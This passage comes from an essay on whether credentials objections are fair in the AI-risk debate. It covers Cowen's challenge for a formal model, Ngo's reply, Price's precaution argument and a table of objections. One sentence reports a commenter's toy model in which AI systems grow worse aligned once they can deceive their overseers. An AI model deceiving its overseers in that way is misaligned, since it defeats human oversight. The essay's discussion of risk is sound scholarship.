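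A person who claims no authority cannot abuse it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that a layperson who judges a technical question is less likely than an expert to mislead others, and so has little or no duty to refrain. He adds, however, that the layperson's judgment is just as unreliable. DiPaolo's account therefore weakens the demand that unqualified people keep quiet, but gives no reason to think those people are right.

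People can also acquire authority without credentials. Some readers trust Yudkowsky because he helped to found the study of AI safety, and he can abuse that trust just as a professor can. *Pseudoexpertise* distinguishes people who falsely claim to be experts from trespassers such as the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who gives opinions about philosophy without claiming to be an expert in it. A self-taught writer invites questions about how he learned a field when he asks readers to trust his knowledge of it, but mostly about his reasoning when he presents that instead.

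Disclaiming expertise doesn't always stop a speaker from relying on their standing. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses in court cannot avoid trespassing merely by saying that they are not speaking as experts on some point. Jurors listen to such a witness because the court has presented him as an expert. Newspapers likewise reported Stephen Hawking's opinion of AI because of who he was, and admitting the limits of his knowledge would not have changed that.

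### The gap and the mistake

A critic who points to missing training is relying on the generalisation that people without it tend to get this kind of question wrong. An actual error is evidence that the generalisation holds for this speaker. Other people can often check the error, and the speaker can correct it.

An outsider may know the facts but lack another kind of competence. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley accept that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but they say an outsider also needs to know how, and to whom, to defer. By deference they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of a debate very seriously, and being cautious about dissent. They say this know-how comes from long experience in a field, and that trespassers almost always lack it. For example, an outsider might quote a paper on what language models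 cannot do without realising that researchers stopped relying on it two years ago.

This is probably the best account of what practitioners mean when they say an outsider "has no feel" for machine learning. Unfortunately, the accusation is easy to make without evidence, because nobody can demonstrate a feel for a subject on request. A critic who makes it should therefore be able to point to a result the outsider trusted too much or an objection they had not heard of.

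The advice is also less helpful where specialists disagree about whom to take seriously. An outsider can learn from practitioners which views on training a network are reasonable, but LeCun and Hinton would give very different answers about which views on extinction are reasonable.

### Allies and moving standards

If a critic objects to the credentials of everyone who disagrees with him and no one who agrees, his objection shows only that he disagrees. This is easy to check by applying the same standard to people on his side. Someone who dismisses a philosopher's fears because she has never trained a model should also dismiss a philosopher who finds those fears silly. Someone who ignores LeCun because he is not an AI safety researcher should consider whether Hinton meets that standard.

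Treating people differently can be reasonable if their claims differ. Someone who says nobody knows what AI will do in 2050 needs less expertise than someone who says it will kill everyone, or that it certainly won't.

It also helps to ask the critic what qualification would be enough. If the critic names one, the speaker may be able to show that they have it. A critic who raises the standard whenever someone meets it was never objecting to credentials. The qualification must also be one that a dissenter could get. Goldman points out that credentials ultimately rest on agreement, because the people who award them check that candidates have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the awarders consider fundamental. This is harmless in chemistry. But if a laboratory hires only people who already fear catastrophe, and its staff then dismiss sceptics for never having worked at such a laboratory,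 they are counting the same disagreement twice, first as a reason not to hire the sceptics and then as a lack of expertise.

### Answering the argument

A missing credential can at most remove a reason to believe a claim, so a critic who thinks the claim is false still has to show what is wrong with it. Nobody has time to do this for every claim. An editor with a thousand manuscripts may reasonably use authors' records to decide which to read first, and a researcher can ignore most strangers who email their theories of consciousness. Lack of time is a weaker excuse when the argument is well known and the critic has already spent time discussing the speaker's age, schooling or friends.

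Novices can learn something from whether an expert answers an opponent, even if they can't judge how good the answer is. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert rebuts all the evidence the other offers, and the other never manages a rebuttal. He thinks this is some indication that the first expert knows more. He notes that speed and polish are much weaker indications, because debaters can rehearse them.

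### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen raised one of the fairest objections of this kind in April 2023. In Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, he asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal that used a formal model to show that the risk from AGI was fairly high. He had asked GPT-4 and many people who should know, and nobody had named one. In a podcast interview quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he contrasted AGI risk with Covid-19 and climate change, where anyone can inspect the models and researchers test them against data.

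Cowen wanted a refereed publication as a credential for the argument, not for the person making it, so a writer with no degree could have supplied one. He also made the standard easier to meet by suggesting that anyone the top journals rejected could post the paper with the referees' reports or try a lesser journal. He said the lack of a paper did not make the warnings wrong, but he invited young readers to consider what they should infer from that absence. The strength of any such inference depends on whether people had tried to write such a paper.

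Cowen also answered an argument by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans. Hendrycks had put the chance of doom above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen raised two points that he thought Hendrycks had largely left out. The first was that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, so for a while selection should favour pleasing ones. The second was that people can set terms that reward an AI system for doing what they want, as employers do with staff they cannot watch all day. Hendrycks could reply that pleasing people is different from being safe, but he would then be discussing the argument and not anyone's qualifications.

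Cowen admitted that many of his own papers were strings of verbal arguments. He thought Hendrycks needed a model because Hendrycks's conclusion was extreme. By the same reasoning, people who are nearly certain that AI is safe need one too, but Cowen did not ask them for one in these posts.

Marginal Revolution (2023) published a reply from Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team. He agreed that people working on AI alignment had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, and his own was under review. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish the danger as a credible scientific hypothesis, and thought that people who found it credible should want more research whether they put the probability at 10% or 90%. This is a good defense of asking for research,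 but it doesn't support someone who claims to know that the probability is 99%.

One commenter on Cowen's challenge imagined trying to model, ten million years ago, the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate, so a forecaster would have had to tell a speculative story about apes inventing weapons. The example shows that a danger can be real before anyone can model it, but also that such a forecaster would have had little basis for being almost certain. Another commenter, discussing the same challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, called any mathematical modelling at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". If that is right, precise probabilities of doom are open to the same complaint.

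Models could still clarify parts of the argument. A third commenter offered $300 for a model of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. Whether this leads to a sudden explosion depends on how large each improvement is. If every round makes a system 10% more capable, it is about 117 times as capable after 50 rounds. If the first round adds 10% and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20%. The verbal description fits both cases, so a model is needed to tell them apart. The commenter sensibly suggested checking that any such model didn't also predict that AI would have destroyed humanity in 1982.

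Some of what Cowen wanted has appeared since. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Ngo's paper in 2024, and *Science* published an article on extreme AI risks by Bengio, Hinton and others that May. Neither derived a high probability of catastrophe from a formal model. "The Economics of p(doom)", a later paper by the economist Jakub Growiec and a co-author, examines scenarios of existential risk and economic growth. Pethokoukis discusses it in *The economics of AI apocalypse*. Such work can help people decide how much a given risk is worth avoiding, but to satisfy Cowen it would also have to derive the risk from assumptions that others could test. Another commenter built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive their overseers. The commenter says Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not actual evidence.

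Critics can no longer say that the case for AI risk has never passed peer review, but they can still reasonably ask for a model that justifies a very high probability.

### The bar for raising an alarm

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that people who warn of a catastrophe should not have to meet the same standard as people who dismiss the warning. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Hospitals put up with many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. Criminal courts instead accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

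Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, because the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. Price grants that Boisjoly's expertise was unusually clear, since he and his colleagues had designed the system that failed. Nobody has comparable knowledge of machines that don't exist yet.

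Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, applies the principle to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called the warnings fearmongering. He says *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be certain enough to say this. He is also sceptical of very dismissive experts, unless they have seriously considered how likely they are to be wrong.

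As a rough rule, a precaution that would prevent a disaster is worth taking if

probability of the disaster × loss > cost of the precaution

A $10 million inquiry that would prevent a disaster doing $10 trillion of damage is worthwhile if the disaster's probability is above one in a million. A $1 trillion halt to AI development that would prevent the same disaster is worthwhile only if the probability is above one in ten. A warning can therefore deserve a hearing without justifying a halt, and Price's low bar applies to the hearing.

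The rule greatly limits what a credentials objection can achieve, because even a completely successful one only returns a listener to her starting estimate. Suppose she started from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Price suggests that an acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Her estimate is 38,000 times that. To dismiss the danger, she would need evidence that it is tiny, and a speaker's lack of a degree is not evidence of that.

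An obvious objection is that this principle would have us take seriously any alarm with large enough stakes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story about an unarmed mugger who asks a man for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward in return. However much the man doubts the promise, the mugger can make up for it by promising more. Price answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities experts give in the case of AI are far from tiny.

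The second answer is only as reliable for AI as those probabilities, and many of them are guesses. The first relies on credentials again, because Price defends the warnings partly by pointing to Stuart Russell's standing. An unknown writer with the same fears has no such standing and would have to offer a mechanism that others can examine, which the mugger never does. Under Price's principle, a warning that slowing AI down would leave humanity without a cure for a deadly pandemic deserves a hearing on the same terms.

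*Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes the opposing view, that people should dismiss low-confidence long-range forecasts and that counting worried experts is a poor substitute for evidence. The point about counting is fair, but having little confidence in a forecast of 5% is not a reason to assume 0%, since the true figure could be higher as well as lower.

### Can a novice use these tests?

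Levy doubts that criteria like Goldman's help novices much. To know whether agreement among experts is independent, a novice would need to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. Fluent rebuttals may come from coaching. In lasting disputes, both sides have people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, who publicly supported climate scepticism, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Track records can also mislead. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that the car needed them. Similarly, anyone can see that LeCun's neural networks work, but that doesn't show whether he is right that they are safe.

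Levy thinks a novice who uses such criteria to settle a dispute commits a version of epistemic trespassing. In his view, people actually extend trust from institutions they already rely on to new people and claims, so those who trust the wrong institutions will be misled however carefully they check. His advice to "trust well" is hard to follow on AI risk, because universities and prize committees have honoured people on both sides.

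The five questions help a novice judge an objection, but they cannot settle whether AI is dangerous. Most of them need no technical knowledge. A reader can see whether a speaker gave reasons, whether a critic named an error, and whether the critic excuses allies or keeps changing the standard. Telling whether the error is real and the answer sound takes expertise, so a critic could pass every test and be wrong, or fail them all and be right about AI. When an objection fails, a reader can reasonably set it aside, but has no new reason to believe the person it was aimed at.

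Simpson and Handfield (2025) accuse Levy of holding that it is rational to defer unquestioningly to supposed authorities, which would leave little use for tests. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that they badly mischaracterise him. He proposes improving the signals that novices see. Trade associations and stock exchanges helped buyers deal safely with strangers, and he wants similar institutions for information. For AI, scored forecasts and Cowen's published referee reports would be a start, because they would let outsiders see how specialists had tested a claim, whoever made it.

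### Five objections

This table applies the tests to objections from several sides of the dispute.

| Objection | What the speaker relied on | Gap and error named? | Same standard for allies? | Qualification that would do | Argument answered? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks on Hawking | Fame and argument | Yes: no experience of building AI; judges machines like people | No sign of a double standard | Working in AI | On speed, not on danger | Fair about timing, weak about danger |
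| LeCun on Marcus | Argument | A gap that did not exist; no resulting error | His own plan fell short of it | Peer-reviewed papers | Partly | Unfair |
| Gebru on LeCun | A brief claim with an example | Yes: research on bias; too much blame on data | Unknown | Learning from the work she named | Mostly by referring him to a tutorial | Fair in general, weak about PULSE |
| Jordan on young laboratory staff | Inside knowledge and argument | A gap, but not in Coxon's case; no resulting error | Unknown | Unclear | Partly | Mostly unfair |
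| Yudkowsky's missing degree | Argument, plus his word for near-certainty | Not by the degree alone | Varies by critic | A degree | By some critics, without mentioning the degree | Weak on its own |

Brooks and Jordan made similar complaints, but Brooks's was better because he gave a standard clear enough for a single counterexample, Russell, to refute it. Jordan's complaint is harder to refute, because Amodei and Altman meet his standard and he doesn't believe them either. He may have good reasons to doubt each person, but too little commercial experience can't be the reason in every case.

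LeCun's remark about Marcus was factually wrong, but that does not show who was right about symbolic reasoning. LeCun had technical reasons for his view, and they would have been just as good if he had not mentioned psychology.

Gebru and LeCun each told someone that he lacked expertise, but Gebru's objection was better because she identified the research that the person she criticized had overlooked. On the narrower question of PULSE, her expertise could not replace an experiment with PULSE's search method.

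Whether the objection to Yudkowsky is fair depends most on who is making it. Critics who point out only that he has no degree give readers very little reason to doubt his argument. Those who question his grasp of deep learning at least point to a relevant skill, but their case would be much stronger if they could show which step of his argument is wrong because he lacks it. Collier came closest to doing so, without mentioning his education.
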